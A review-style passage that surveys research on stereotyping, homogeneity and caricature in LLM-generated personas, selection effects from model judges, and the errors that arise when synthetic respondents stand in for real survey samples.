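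Fixed lists of stereotypes have a similar weakness. *Marked Personas* also used published lists of words stereotypically associated with Black and White people to compare the generated texts with descriptions that Black and White Americans had written for an earlier study. The generated texts contained more of the listed words than the human texts, but only pleasant words such as "tall" and "athletic", while the human texts contained a wider range. GPT-3.5 used more words from the list of Black stereotypes in its White personas than in its Black ones. By that list, its Black personas were less stereotyped, but the list had no entry for the repeated references to resilience.

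Efforts to remove bias may have contributed to the flattery. In GPT-3.5's texts, "independent" was distinctive only of women, and "leader" and "powerful" only of Black people. Cheng and colleagues suspect that the developers' safeguards produced these words, but OpenAI had not published enough about its methods for them to confirm this. They also note that the item closest to stereotyping in OpenAI's published instructions for raters was whether an answer "denigrates a protected class". A rater following that rule would have no reason to object to a flattering stereotype.

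A model that writes flattering descriptions may still have negative associations. In *LLMs Reproduce Stereotypes of Sexual and Gender Minorities*, Ostrow and Lopez used survey questions about how society sees different groups. Both people and models responded with more negative stereotypes of sexual and gender minorities. A model that describes a non-binary person admiringly may therefore answer a questionnaire much less favourably.

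### Testing for caricature

Some simulated people talk about their own group even when the topic is unrelated. When GPT-4 wrote forum comments about computers and electronics, it discussed the equipment when simulating a "person" but wrote about identity when simulating a "nonbinary person". *CoMPosT* treats this as caricature and measures it with two tests.

The first is individuation, or whether a program can tell the simulated person from a default one. GPT-4 writes 100 comments on a topic as, say, a retired secretary, and another 100 as a "person". Software converts each comment into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. A classifier trained on 80% of the comments then predicts which of the two personas produced each of the rest. If its accuracy is 50%, which is no better than guessing, nothing sets the simulation apart from the default, so it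 cannot be a caricature.

A high accuracy is not a fault in itself, since retired secretaries may really have different views from other people. The second test therefore measures exaggeration. The researchers collect two further kinds of vocabulary, using the log-odds method: words typical of the persona when the prompt gives no topic, and words typical of the topic when the prompt gives no persona. The difference between the average embeddings of these two sets of words defines a line, or axis, from topic to persona. The exaggeration score is

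exaggeration = (s − s₀) / (s₁ − s₀)

where *s* is how closely the simulated comments align with the persona end of the axis, s₀ is the same figure for a default person writing about the topic, and s₁ is the figure for the persona writing about nothing in particular. If s₀ is 0.1, s₁ is 0.5 and *s* is 0.3, the score is 0.5. A secretary who discusses laptops much as anyone would scores near 0. One who ignores the laptops and describes her roses scores near 1.

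The study covered 15 personas, 30 pairs of forum topics and 30 interview questions. Every persona could be distinguished from the default at better than chance, and in interviews the average accuracy was above 95% for each one. In the forum comments, exaggeration was highest for non-binary, Black, Hispanic, Middle Eastern and conservative personas. In the interviews, the 80-year-old persona was also among the most exaggerated. Broad, uncontroversial topics such as health and relationships produced more caricature than specific ones. This may be because a broad topic gives a model little to write about except the person.

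Comments from simulated women scored low on exaggeration but still contained stereotypes. One simulated woman, given no topic, wrote enthusiastically about her new vacuum cleaner, and the researchers found other gender stereotypes in low-scoring comments. The exaggeration score measures how far a persona displaces the topic, so it misses stereotypes in comments that stay on topic. For example, if Ingrid answers a question about laptops by explaining in detail why they frighten her, her answer is highly stereotypical but hardly counts as a caricature.

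Another problem is that models tend to give an unspecified "person" a Western, White and male point of view. A group that resembles this default will have a low individuation score even if the model describes it badly.

### How alike a group's members are

A hundred copies of Ingrid would be a severe case of flattening, which means showing the members of a group as more alike than they are. To measure it, researchers compare every description of a group with every other. Cosine similarity, written cos, measures how closely two embeddings point in the same direction, with 1 for identical texts. The average distance among *n* descriptions is

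average distance = 2 / (n(n − 1)) × Σ (1 − cos(eᵢ, eⱼ))

where eᵢ and eⱼ are the embeddings of two descriptions and the sum covers every pair. If three profiles have similarities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6, the distances are 0.1, 0.4 and 0.4, and the average is 0.3. For a hundred identical Ingrids it is zero.

*Large Language Models Portray Socially Subordinate Groups as More Homogeneous* (Lee, Montgomery and Lai, 2024) found that ChatGPT's texts about African, Asian and Hispanic Americans were more alike than its texts about White Americans. People show the same bias when they judge how much the members of a group vary. *Implicit Bias in LLMs* (2025), a survey of the research, calls the pattern homogeneity bias and notes that it can be hard to detect. Lee and colleagues tested an early version of ChatGPT, and later experiments suggested that small, arbitrary changes to a prompt can alter the pattern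 considerably.

Descriptions can have similar embeddings even when the people in them lead different lives. If a model often writes "as an Asian woman" but rarely "as a White man", the repeated phrase alone will make the Asian women's texts more alike. Average distance between embeddings can also hide a shared trait. Descriptions of a hundred retired secretaries with different families, homes and hobbies would look varied by this measure even if every one of the secretaries feared smartphones.

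Results can also depend on what the embedding captures. *A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators* (2026) audits newer image models. It calculates a similarity gap by subtracting the similarity between groups from the similarity within each group. Darker-skinned faces were more alike than lighter ones in every model. But in Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo, the gap was larger for White people's faces than for Asian people's (0.107 against 0.065). In both models with published figures, pictures of Asian people were more uniform in overall style than in their faces.

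### A study that found no difference between groups

Sethi, Salminen and colleagues (2025), in *When AI Writes Personas*, found no meaningful link between a persona's age, gender or country and the variety of words in its description. They analysed 450 personas from GPT-4o with 11 measures of vocabulary. The simplest is the type-token ratio, which divides the number of different words by the total number of words. One profile of a farmer repeated "farm" so often that it scored 0.59, while a profile of a college student scored 0.82. Only two of the measures were related to age, both very weakly. In another 150 personas from five models, vocabulary differed between models, and Gemini 1.5 Pro's was the most varied.

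This does not contradict the studies that found flattening, because Sethi and colleagues measured variety within each description. They first removed names and common words such as "she" and "has". If we do the same to the two profiles of Ingrid in the first section, no remaining word appears more than once in either, so both have a perfect ratio of 1. A hundred copies of the stereotyped profile would each get that same score.

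The result is evidence against one possible bias, that models write in poorer or more repetitive language about some groups. Sethi and colleagues say it does not show that the models are unbiased, and they call for studies of meaning and sentence structure as well.

### Comparing models with people's own accounts

In *A Tale of Two Identities*, Narayanan Venkit, Li and colleagues (2026) make the most detailed comparison with real people. They asked Americans of different races six questions, including "Please describe yourself" and "Please describe your average day". After removing 15 people whose answers an AI detector had flagged, they had 126 participants and 756 answers.

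They then asked GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek v2.5 the same questions. Each model answered as a counterpart of every participant under four conditions, in which the prompt gave the person's race alone; race and age; race, age and gender; or a full profile that added occupation, nationality and relationship status. This produced 126 × 4 × 3 = 1,512 personas and 9,072 answers.

The researchers applied the log-odds method with White people as the reference group. The table shows some of the ten most distinctive words on each side.

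| Group | Generated personas | People's own answers |
|---|---|---|
| Black | Atlanta, resilience, justice, uplift, jazz | skills, home, analytical, career, tech |
| American Indian or Alaska Native | ancestor, land, traditions, elders, wisdom | learn, helping, business, festival, native |
| Asian | parents, heritage, immigrant, expectations, kimchi | learning, math, patient, anime, games |
| Hispanic | abuela (grandmother), salsa, arroz (rice), roots, heritage | technical, science, God, design, freedom |
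| White | Midwest, hiking, kids, honesty, town | husband, home, southern, house, children |

Race remained prominent in the generated answers even when the prompt gave a full profile. An earlier version of *A Tale of Two Identities* (2025) includes a generated persona of an African American woman in engineering who calls resilience a defining trait and says she has often been the only woman and person of colour in the room. The human answer printed beside it is by a single parent of five who volunteers as a patient advocate and spends "too much quality time" in doctors' offices.

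Some of the words people used to describe themselves match stereotypes, such as "math", "anime" and "games" for Asian Americans. Each of these groups had only 21 to 28 people, so a word could also make the list because a few enthusiasts used it.

The generated answers were more positive than the human ones in every racial group. For Hispanic personas, the generated answers averaged 0.81 on one sentiment program, compared with 0.48 for the human answers. The generated answers also used more elaborate language, averaging about 1.7 on a score that combines word rarity with the range of meanings in a text, compared with 0.66 for the human answers.

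The researchers measured variety as the average distance between answers. The models' overall scores rose from 1.62 with only race in the prompt to 1.71 with a full profile, but people scored 1.91. The researchers also calculated what they call novelty, which is twice the gap between the average distance within a group and the average distance in the whole collection. It is high when answers cluster by race. The models scored between 0.31 and 0.45, and people scored 0.11, so race predicted what a generated persona would write much better than it predicted what a real person would write.

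The scores for each group, from prompts that gave only race, show where the variety was missing.

| Group | Diversity, models | Diversity, people | Novelty, models | Novelty, people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 1.388 | 1.878 | 0.172 | 0.015 |
| American Indian or Alaska Native | 1.101 | 1.905 | 0.334 | 0.015 |
| Asian | 1.110 | 1.857 | 0.290 | 0.036 |
| Hispanic | 1.190 | 1.974 | 0.246 | 0.051 |
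| White | 1.684 | 1.917 | 0.060 | 0.007 |

The diversity scores are too high to be plain average distances, although that is the published formula given above. A large set of texts cannot all point in opposite directions, so the highest possible average for n texts is n / (n − 1), or 1.05 for 21 texts. The researchers must have used a different scale, perhaps by doubling the result. If they scaled both kinds of text the same way, the comparison between models and people still holds, but the scores should not be compared with those of other studies.

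The overall scores also seem to understate the flattening. With race-only prompts, the models' overall diversity was 1.62, but their diversity within four of the five groups in the table was well below that. This would happen if the researchers pooled everyone's answers, because differences between groups would then add to the total. Within groups, the models' scores ranged from 1.10 to 1.68, compared with 1.86 to 1.97 for people.

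Part of this gap comes from the prompts. The 26 Asian participants differ in age and job, but the model received the same race-only prompt for all of them, so its answers were unlikely to be as varied as the participants. Sparse prompts cannot explain the difference between groups, however, because the prompts for White participants were just as short and produced far more varied answers.

The novelty and diversity results are also not independent, because both measures depend on the average distance within a group. When a group's answers become more alike, its diversity falls and its novelty usually rises.

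The human answers are also open to doubt. Participants were supposed to write at least 500 words per question, but the whole survey took up to 30 minutes. Writing six answers of that length in 30 minutes would require typing 100 words a minute, so many people probably wrote much less. If the models' answers were longer, length alone could account for some of the differences. The AI detector may also have removed some people who didn't use AI but write in a formulaic way, which would make the remaining answers look more varied.

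### What to compare a generated profile with

In the study by Narayanan Venkit and colleagues, the human participants and the models did slightly different tasks. The participants described themselves without being given a label, while the models received prompts such as "You are a 32-year-old Black woman", which suggest that race matters to the answer. A person following Grice's maxim of giving the information a conversation seems to need would probably mention race more often after such a prompt.

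People also produce stereotypes when they describe someone from only a demographic label. The human texts in *Marked Personas* came from a study by Gauri Kambhatla and colleagues, who asked Black and White Americans to describe themselves, then to imagine being of the other race and describe themselves again. The descriptions of imagined Black people were the most stereotyped. Model descriptions that seem biased compared with self-descriptions may therefore be no more stereotyped than the ones people write when imagining someone else.

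Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024), in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups*, used both comparisons. In studies with 3,200 people and 16 identities, they collected answers from members of each group and from outsiders imitating them. Four models from 2023 answered the same questions, such as "What is it like to be a woman in American society today?" The researchers measured whether the models' answers were closer to the members' or the outsiders'.

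The study used six measures of closeness on four models, giving 24 comparisons for each identity. On the question about living with an identity, the models' answers were significantly closer to the outsiders' answers in 23 comparisons for White people, 18 for people with impaired vision and 16 for non-binary people. In one answer about immigration, GPT-4 had a person with impaired vision mention being unable to see pictures of crowds at the border. The effect was not universal, and it did not appear when the task was to judge whether a message was offensive.

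The models did worst with White people, even though *Marked Personas* treats White people as the default. Wang and colleagues suggest that White people seldom mention their own race, so text that labels someone as White often comes from somebody else. A model may write easily about an unlabelled person who happens to be White but still produce an outsider's view when the prompt includes the word "White".

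The members' own answers are the right standard for a survey simulation, because they are what the simulation is supposed to replace. A design persona, by contrast, is an outsider's account of a user, and a designer needs to know whether its facts are right more than whether the user would have chosen the same words. Self-descriptions are an imperfect guide to those facts, since people leave out what seems too ordinary or embarrassing to mention. For example, a retired secretary who doesn't mention a phone may still own one. None of these text comparisons checked such facts against records of how people live.

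### Guessing the group from the personality

All these studies give a model a group and look at the traits it adds. *The Personality Trap* started with traits and looked at the groups the models assigned, as Kahneman and Tversky did with people in their Tom W. study. Five models invented people from questionnaire answers. Each model had to state a gender, race, religion and sexual orientation for 826 people, so the researchers could count the results.

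Given the same answers, the models generated very different populations. GPT-3.5 made 91% of the people women, GPT-4o made 26% women, and the smallest Llama model made everyone a White heterosexual man. Repeated runs of each model gave nearly the same figures. When everyone's psychoticism score was raised to the maximum, two models changed most people's gender.

| Model | Non-binary people, original answers | Non-binary people, highest psychoticism |
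|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 29.2% | 88.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.2% | 96.7% |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.1% | 0.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Under 0.1% | 0.4% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0% | 0% |

The researchers know of no evidence linking psychoticism to being non-binary or LGBTQ+. Because the scale is associated with aggression and antisocial behaviour, they worry that the models treat these identities as a disorder. The models may instead have reacted to the scale's association with unconventionality. The flattering self-descriptions in *Marked Personas* would not have revealed this link, because their prompts stated the gender.

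The counts can't be compared with a real population, because the original questionnaire answers came from GPT-4o playing students. The highest psychoticism score, 6 out of 6, is also far above the original average of 0.85, and models may behave differently with more typical answers.

Counts do show which groups are missing. *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* (2026), a survey of research on varied output, distinguishes stereotyping from erasure, in which a group hardly appears at all. With the original answers, none of the five models generated any Muslim or Jewish people. A study that names the group in every prompt cannot detect erasure, because the prompt ensures that the group appears.

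### Stereotypes in tone

Some stereotypes appear in how a persona talks. In *Understanding Down Syndrome Stereotypes in LLM-Based Personas*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) interviewed ten caregivers and specialists who had tried Persona-L, a system that simulates conversations with people who have Down syndrome. The system looks up relevant passages in a collection of published material before it answers.

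The participants found much of the content accurate, including the references to visual schedules and social skills groups, but they objected to the relentless cheerfulness. "Everything has an exclamation point," one complained, and several said that real people with Down syndrome also get sad, bored and frustrated. The personas also spoke in long, polished sentences that one participant compared to a job interview. The stereotyped tone made the personas less lifelike to these readers, as we would expect if believability depends on how well readers know the group.

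Wu and colleagues also built a stereotype detector into the system. It classifies one sentence at a time and was right 82% of the time overall. For stereotypes about Down syndrome, its F1 score, which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, was 99%. But the test set apparently contained only 34 such sentences. GPT-4 had generated most of the Down syndrome examples from 30 that the researchers started with, so the test sentences may have closely resembled the training ones.

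Even a perfect detector of this kind would have trouble with stereotypical cheerfulness. Anyone might say "I love music!", and the sentence becomes part of a stereotype only because none of the hundred sentences around it is gloomy.

The interviews also show how hard it is to decide what the right description would be. Participants criticised the system for setting the maximum age at 40, which suggested to them that people with Down syndrome die young. Yet one participant thought a job as a waiter was unrealistic for most people with the condition, and another said that teamwork was never a strength in the children she had worked with. These views may be accurate observations, or they may be stereotypes themselves. None of the participants had Down syndrome, and people who do might have disagreed.

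## How choosing the most convincing profiles multiplies stereotypes

Builders can easily generate more profiles than they need. A person or a second language model, called a judge, then scores each profile for realism or a related quality, and the builder discards the low scorers. This selection can make the set more stereotyped even if every remaining profile is believable.

Suppose, with invented figures, that half of 1,000 profiles are stereotyped, and that a judge accepts 90% of those but only 60% of the others. The survivors are 450 stereotyped profiles and 300 others, so the stereotyped share has risen from 50% to 60%. If *s* is the share before selection, and *a* and *b* are the acceptance rates for stereotyped and other profiles, then

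new share = s × a / (s × a + (1 − s) × b)

Each round of selection raises the odds that a profile is stereotyped by a factor of a/b, which is 1.5 here. If the builder gives the survivors to a model as examples and the next batch has the same mix, a second round raises the share of stereotyped profiles to 69%, and a third raises it to 77%. Screening the same 750 survivors again would change nothing if the judge repeated its decisions.

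A stricter cut-off strengthens the effect. If the scores of both kinds of profile follow bell curves of equal width, acceptance rates of 90% and 60% mean that stereotyped profiles score about one standard deviation higher on average. If the builder then raises the cut-off until only 20% of the stereotyped profiles pass, only about 3% of the others will pass, and the stereotyped share will rise from 50% to 87% in one round.

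All of this assumes that judges accept stereotyped profiles more often than others. If the acceptance rates were equal, the share of stereotyped profiles would stay at 50%, and if they were reversed, it would fall to 40%, then 31%, then 23%. A judge may favor stereotyped profiles simply by rewarding consistency, since their details seldom clash. But the assumption still needs evidence, because human readers' ratings of personas did not settle it.

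### What existing filters remove

Few published filters score realism directly, but *PersonaFactory* (Doan, Yukhymenko and Schlag, 2026) describes one that does. Three models generated 795,743 profiles for rewriting chat messages in the styles of different users. A fourth model scored each profile on several criteria, including coherence, plausibility, realism and the severity of any stereotypes. It gave an average realism score of 2.85 out of 3 and accepted 95.5% of the profiles.

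Other filters score related qualities. In *PERSONA* (2024), GPT-4 removed census-based profiles that it rated inconsistent. *Population-Aligned Persona Generation for LLM-based Social Simulation* (2025) built personas from people's online posts and used a model to check, among other things, whether each persona was faithful to the posts.

The share of profiles that a filter removes limits how much it can change the proportion of stereotyped ones. That proportion rises most when every rejected profile is unstereotyped. The last column of the table shows this case for a set that starts out half stereotyped.

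| Filter | Main quality checked | Share removed | Highest possible stereotyped share |
|---|---|---|---|
| *PersonaFactory* | Coherence, plausibility and realism | 4.5% | 52% |
| *PERSONA* | Consistency | 8.5% | 55% |
| *Population-Aligned Persona Generation* | Faithfulness to source and text quality | About 30% | 71% |

A single pass through the first two filters could therefore do little harm of this kind, so any large effect would have to come from stricter filters or repeated rounds.

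Correcting profiles can push them toward stereotypes, just as selection does. Before a second round of judging, Doan and colleagues automatically corrected profiles in which computer skills seemed too low for a technical job. Most such corrections are probably right, but they also remove any real exceptions.

The *PersonaFactory* judge flagged only 0.2% of profiles for more than trivial stereotyping. This may be partly because the researchers had already started choosing occupations independently of region, after their first Swiss profiles included too many watchmakers and software engineers. The judge may also have missed stereotypes because it scored profiles one at a time. *PersonaFeedback* (2025) describes a screening process that excluded personas "reliant on stereotypes", but it also excluded internally contradictory ones. A strict reader could reject the second Ingrid as contradictory.

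### People who find the stereotype realistic

Some people use stereotypes to decide what is realistic. In *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents*, Alexander, Li and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.4 make everyday decisions as personas that differed in race, gender identity or politics. They collected 506 situations in which the groups chose differently, then showed 500 Americans pairs of these situations and asked which one more deserved a review for bias.

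The researchers analysed 451 written explanations from 88 participants. In 13 of them, participants defended a difference by appealing to a stereotype, and in 9 they rejected a difference because it contradicted a stereotype. When simulated men called a child's caregiver more often than simulated women did, one participant thought the numbers were wrong because "Women are more attentive to children's needs for sure." But in 40 explanations, participants objected to a difference because it was a stereotype.

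The numbers are small, and the participants were choosing cases for review, not accepting or rejecting profiles. Their explanations show that the assumption holds for some people, but not how common such people are. Alexander and colleagues advise against adjusting simulations solely to match what crowds find realistic.

Participants were better at noticing uniformity. In 59 explanations, they said that a whole group had made the same choice or that one group differed sharply from the rest. They could see this because the researchers showed them results for whole groups.

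### Judges and predictable text

Research on model judges has mostly examined predictable text, of which stereotypes may be one kind. A common measure is perplexity:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln P(wᵢ | w₁, …, wᵢ₋₁))

where *N* is the number of tokens. A perplexity of 10 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain about each token as if it were choosing among ten equally likely ones.

In *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024) tested now-obsolete language models as judges, using 33,000 conversations from Chatbot Arena, where people compare two models' answers to the same question. GPT-4 agreed with people in 94.5% of the cases where they preferred its own answer, but in only 42.5% of those where they preferred the other model's. To find out why, Wataoka and colleagues examined six models for which they could calculate perplexity, a measure of how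 unexpected a text is to a model. In four of them, lower perplexity raised an answer's chance of winning more than it did with human voters. The effect was much the same whether or not the judge had written the answer, which suggests that judges favour familiar text in general. However, careless votes could explain part of the difference from people, because they would weaken any pattern in the human results.

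In *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models*, Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026) compared 100 stories by people with 100 by five recent models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. A different model, Llama 3.3 70B, and a group of 115 people scored each story from 1 to 5 on 11 qualities, without being told who or what had written it. The quality closest to realism was authenticity, defined as a genuine and personal voice.

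| Quality | People: human-written | People: generated | Judge: human-written | Judge: generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authenticity | 3.27 | 3.50 | 4.42 | 4.97 |
| Originality | 3.13 | 3.18 | 4.68 | 5.00 |
| Surprise | 3.20 | 3.07 | 4.77 | 4.90 |
| Overall creativity | 3.16 | 3.27 | 4.90 | 5.00 |

The judge scored the generated stories significantly higher on all 11 qualities, while people did so on only two, authenticity and elaboration. Stories with higher perplexity also tended to get lower scores from the judge, even for surprise. Each story received only about two human ratings, so they are a rough standard. Some differences in style may also have disappeared, because most participants were native Italian speakers who could read the stories in translation, and Gemini had translated the human-written ones.

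If a builder screened a mixture of human-written and generated profiles, this preference would tend to make the judge discard the human-written ones. It would matter less if all the profiles were generated. Among the generated stories alone, higher perplexity went with very slightly higher scores, and nearly every story scored close to the maximum of 5, so the judge would filter out very few profiles.

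### A small change during training

Post-training hardly increased the preference for predictable stories in Nik Khah and Bahreini's two model families, although it made the models' own stories more predictable. The families were OLMo-2 and Zephyr, with 7 billion parameters per model, and each version of each model compared 200 pairs of stories written by the other family. The researchers showed every pair in both orders and recorded the probability *p* that the judge assigned to one of the two stories being better. They then fitted

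p = a + b × (difference in surprisal per token) + c × (difference in log length)

A negative *b* means that the judge favours the more predictable story when length is held constant.

| Training stage of the judge | b, OLMo-2 | b, Zephyr |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | −0.057 | +0.024 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | −0.048 | +0.023 |
| DPO | −0.064 | +0.076 |
| Reinforcement learning | −0.069 | No such stage |

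The OLMo-2 judges slightly favoured predictable stories from the start, while the Zephyr judges slightly favoured less predictable ones. Estimates from only ten story prompts are imprecise, so Nik Khah and Bahreini also calculated the largest increase the data could have missed. At 95% confidence, training increased the preference for the more predictable story by at most 2.7 percentage points on an average pair.

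The stories in an average pair read by the OLMo-2 judges differed by 0.40 in surprisal, so the fully trained judge picked the more predictable one about 2.8 points more often than chance (0.069 × 0.40). Suppose that stereotyped profiles are more predictable than others by the same amount, and that a builder repeatedly draws two profiles at random and keeps the one the judge prefers. If each round's winners set the next round's mix, a stereotyped share of 50% would rise to 51.4% after one round and to about 64% after ten. With the invented judge at the start of this section, the share passed 64% in two rounds.

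These results are compatible with the two earlier studies, which compared fully trained judges with people and did not follow the judges through training. A judge may favour predictable text before post-training and continue to do so afterwards. The later study also used much smaller models than Llama 3.3 70B. Each of its pairs combined stories from different training stages, so it could not separate a preference for predictable writing from a preference for the writing of a particular stage.

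Some preference for predictable text may also be justified. Nik Khah and Bahreini tried to produce good stories that differed only in predictability, but raising the temperature to 1.3 made some of them incoherent. In one, a river was missing from a map that had just shown it. The two researchers preferred the more predictable story in six of eight pairs, without knowing which was which. A profile can likewise be improbable because its details contradict each other, and a judge is right to reject it in that case.

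The wording of the question mattered more than the judges' training stage. All the judges could tell a story from a scrambled copy when asked which was "better", but none of the post-trained judges could do so reliably when asked which was "more creative". One Zephyr judge chose the scrambled copy 87% of the time. A builder who asks a judge for the "more realistic" profile could first test it on scrambled profiles before trusting its scores.

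### Typical pictures with a mistake

Image generation has a similar selection step, in which developers use automatic metrics to score how well a picture matches its prompt. Roy, Bhatia and Eger (2026), in *Prototypicality Bias Reveals Blindspots in Multimodal Evaluation Metrics*, tested whether such metrics favour a typical picture over a correct one. One prompt described an uneducated person in a study with exactly one closed book on the desk. The correct picture followed the prompt but showed someone from a group less stereotypically associated with the description. The other picture showed someone who fitted the stereotype better, but it had a detail wrong, such as the number of books.

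On 300 pairs of this kind, covering religion, nationality and sexual orientation, most human raters chose the correct picture 86% of the time. GPT-5 gave it the higher score in 51% of pairs and CLIPScore, an older and widely used metric, in 28%. A metric that ignored the books and favoured neither person would be right about half the time, so CLIPScore's result suggests that it favours the stereotype. GPT-5's result is close to that baseline, so it is weak evidence of a preference for typical people.

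This test involves demographic stereotypes, but it measures whether a picture matches a prompt. Someone judging a written profile for realism usually has no prompt to check it against, so typicality could influence them more, or they could rely on other signs instead.

### Scores that favour some stereotypes and not others

The most direct evidence about written stereotypes comes from reward models, which developers train on people's preferences to score new answers automatically. In *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*, Ghazaryan and Dönmez (2026) had reward models score 2,123 pairs of short continuations. In each pair, one continuation fitted a stereotype and the other contradicted it. Leading models tended to score the stereotypical continuation higher for gender and profession but lower for race and religion, so the overall average was close to zero. Reward models that did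 better on a standard benchmark tended to avoid racial stereotypes more, but not gender stereotypes.

Selecting profiles by these scores would probably make stereotypes about gender and jobs more common and those about race less common. Whether a stereotype becomes more or less common also depends on the reward model. *Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) found stereotypes in the preferences of seven earlier reward models, but they differed from model to model.

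Even this evidence may not apply to profiles. Many of the test sentences are openly hostile, such as one that calls an Arab man a probable terrorist. Developers train models to avoid such statements, whereas the stereotypes in generated profiles are usually flattering or harmless in tone. A reward model that gives the terrorist sentence a low score might still give a high score to a profile of a resilient Black woman or a retired secretary who grows roses. Reward models also score how good an answer is, which is not the same as how realistic a person seems.

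None of these studies measured whether a model judge rates a stereotyped profile as more realistic than an equally well-written one that breaks the stereotype. The experiment proposed for human readers, which swaps the smartphone sentences between Ingrid and Jonas, would also work with a model judge, which could rate thousands of such pairs cheaply. If the judge used the builder's own question and cut-off, the results would give the two acceptance rates, *a* and *b*, and show how much that filter multiplies stereotypes, if at all.

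## Errors that appear when profiles replace real people

A set of believable profiles can still give wrong answers when a researcher surveys it in place of people. Comparisons with real surveys can reveal these errors, but only if the researcher separately checks the overall average, the gaps between groups, the spread within each group, and the combinations of traits. A simulation can match the overall average exactly and still get the other three wrong.

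### Two groups and a correct total

Suppose a population has two groups of equal size, and a proposal has the support of 55% of one group and 45% of the other, so overall support is 50%. A company simulates the population with generated profiles and gets 80% and 20%. The simulated total is also 50%, so checking only the total would not reveal that the gap between the groups is 60 points instead of 10.

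The total spread passes too, because the variance of a yes-or-no answer, p(1 − p), depends only on the overall share. The error lies in how that variance divides. If p̄ is overall support and p_g is support in group *g*, then for groups of equal size

p̄(1 − p̄) = average of p_g(1 − p_g) + average of (p_g − p̄)²

The variance in the real population is 0.25 = 0.2475 + 0.0025, where the first term on the right is disagreement within groups and the second is the difference between them. In the simulation, it is 0.25 = 0.16 + 0.09. Group membership accounts for 1% of the variance among real people and 36% among simulated ones. When a simulation matches the real total on a yes-or-no question, exaggerating the difference between groups and understating the disagreement within them are the same error. On a five-point scale, they can occur separately, since a simulation could match both groups' averages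 and still give every member of a group the same answer.

Now suppose there is a second proposal with the same support in each group, and that within a group, people's views on the two proposals are unrelated.

| | Real population | Simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Overall support for each proposal | 50% | 50% |
| Gap between the groups | 10 points | 60 points |
| Chance that two members of the same group disagree | 49.5% | 32% |
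| People who support both proposals | 25% | 34% |
| Correlation between the two answers | 0.01 | 0.36 |

The last row could badly mislead a company. If the proposals were products, people in the simulation who want one would tend to want the other, so the company might sell them as a bundle. Real customers show almost no such tendency. The simulation creates it by exaggerating the same group difference twice.

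### Gaps that are too large

In September 2026, the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, published a test of whether AI-generated survey data could duplicate the results of high-quality opinion polls. The simulated respondents were digital twins, which are models that answer as particular real people based on information about them. *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (Smith et al., 2026) reports that the twins tended to exaggerate the differences between demographic groups and made some answers look nearly universal.

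Simulated respondents can be too uniform or too divided between groups, but they can hardly be both on the same question. If 98% of all simulated respondents agree, there is almost no room for a gap between groups. A simulation that makes both errors must therefore make them on different questions, and a single score for average accuracy would not show which error affects which questions.

*Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (Smith, 2026) also reports in its overview that the twins were especially error-prone for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults. Pew is not a neutral party, since it has spent decades interviewing people and states in the report that speaking to the public is essential to measuring opinion. But its findings agree with those of Bordalo and colleagues, who found that people exaggerated the gap between liberals and conservatives in nearly every comparison.

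Verasight, which sells surveys of real people, has an even clearer interest in the outcome, but its reports contain more figures. In its first test, simulated samples came within four percentage points of the real totals on common political questions. According to its *Synthetic Sampling Report IV*, the average error for subgroups was 10 points and could reach 30 points for the smallest ones. Some of that error comes from the human survey, because small subgroups give unreliable figures. With 50 people in a subgroup, the usual margin of error is about 14 points either way, which could explain part of a 30-point error but probably not all of it.

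A company also can't count on the total being right. Morris, Leff and Enns tested a set of twins called THESEUS in *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, another Verasight report. They came within 2.1 points of a real poll on approval of President Trump and within 1.8 points on which party people wanted in Congress. On newer or less prominent questions, the twins were off by as much as 12.8 points. Pollsters ask the first two questions constantly and publish the answers, so a model can do well on them by reproducing answers from its training data.

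Morris and colleagues also raised the number of simulated respondents from 500 to 5,000, and the average error fell only from 6.8 points to 6.7. In a survey of real people, chance error shrinks with the square root of the sample size. For an evenly split question the standard error is

√(0.5 × 0.5 / n)

which is 2.2 points for 500 people and 0.7 for 5,000. A larger sample reduces only this part of the error. If the profiles themselves lean the wrong way, ten times as many of them will lean the same way, and the narrower margin of error will make a wrong figure look more certain.

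Election results can test synthetic data without relying on another survey being right. In Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?*, synthetic data had a root-mean-square error of 8.3 points on the margin between the two parties across 14 races, compared with 6.4 points for polling averages on the same day. This measure counts large misses more heavily. The gap is modest, and 14 races is a small sample. Polls of real people also miss, so a simulation doesn't have to be perfect to be as useful as a poll.

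### When the survey average does better

The evidence is not limited to exaggerated gaps. *When LLMs Speak for Groups* (Ratto, 2026) compared answers from three leading models with ten high-quality surveys from the United States and Canada. The models answered as members of groups defined by sex, age, education, race or ethnicity, income and employment. The questions covered health, employment, crime, politics, technology use, education and values.

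The models' answers for specific groups were less accurate than giving every group the survey's average answer. Depending on the topic, the models made the gaps between groups too large or too small. They rarely got right which groups differed most. Across all questions, they were less accurate for people with less education, lower incomes or no work, and for racial and ethnic minorities.

It may seem odd that a single number for everyone can beat an answer tailored to each group. In the invented example, it does so easily. Giving both groups 50% is wrong by 5 points for each, while the simulation's 80% and 20% are wrong by 25. More generally, suppose that a simulation has the right total and multiplies every group's real distance from it by *k*. If *d* is a group's real distance from the total, the errors are

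error of the simulation = |k − 1| × |d|

error of the survey average = |d|

The simulation is more accurate than the survey average only if *k*, the simulated gap between groups divided by the real gap, is between 0 and 2. The simulation can exaggerate the gap and still be more accurate, but if it more than doubles the gap, the survey average is closer. The survey average is also closer if *k* is negative, which means the simulation has the groups the wrong way round.

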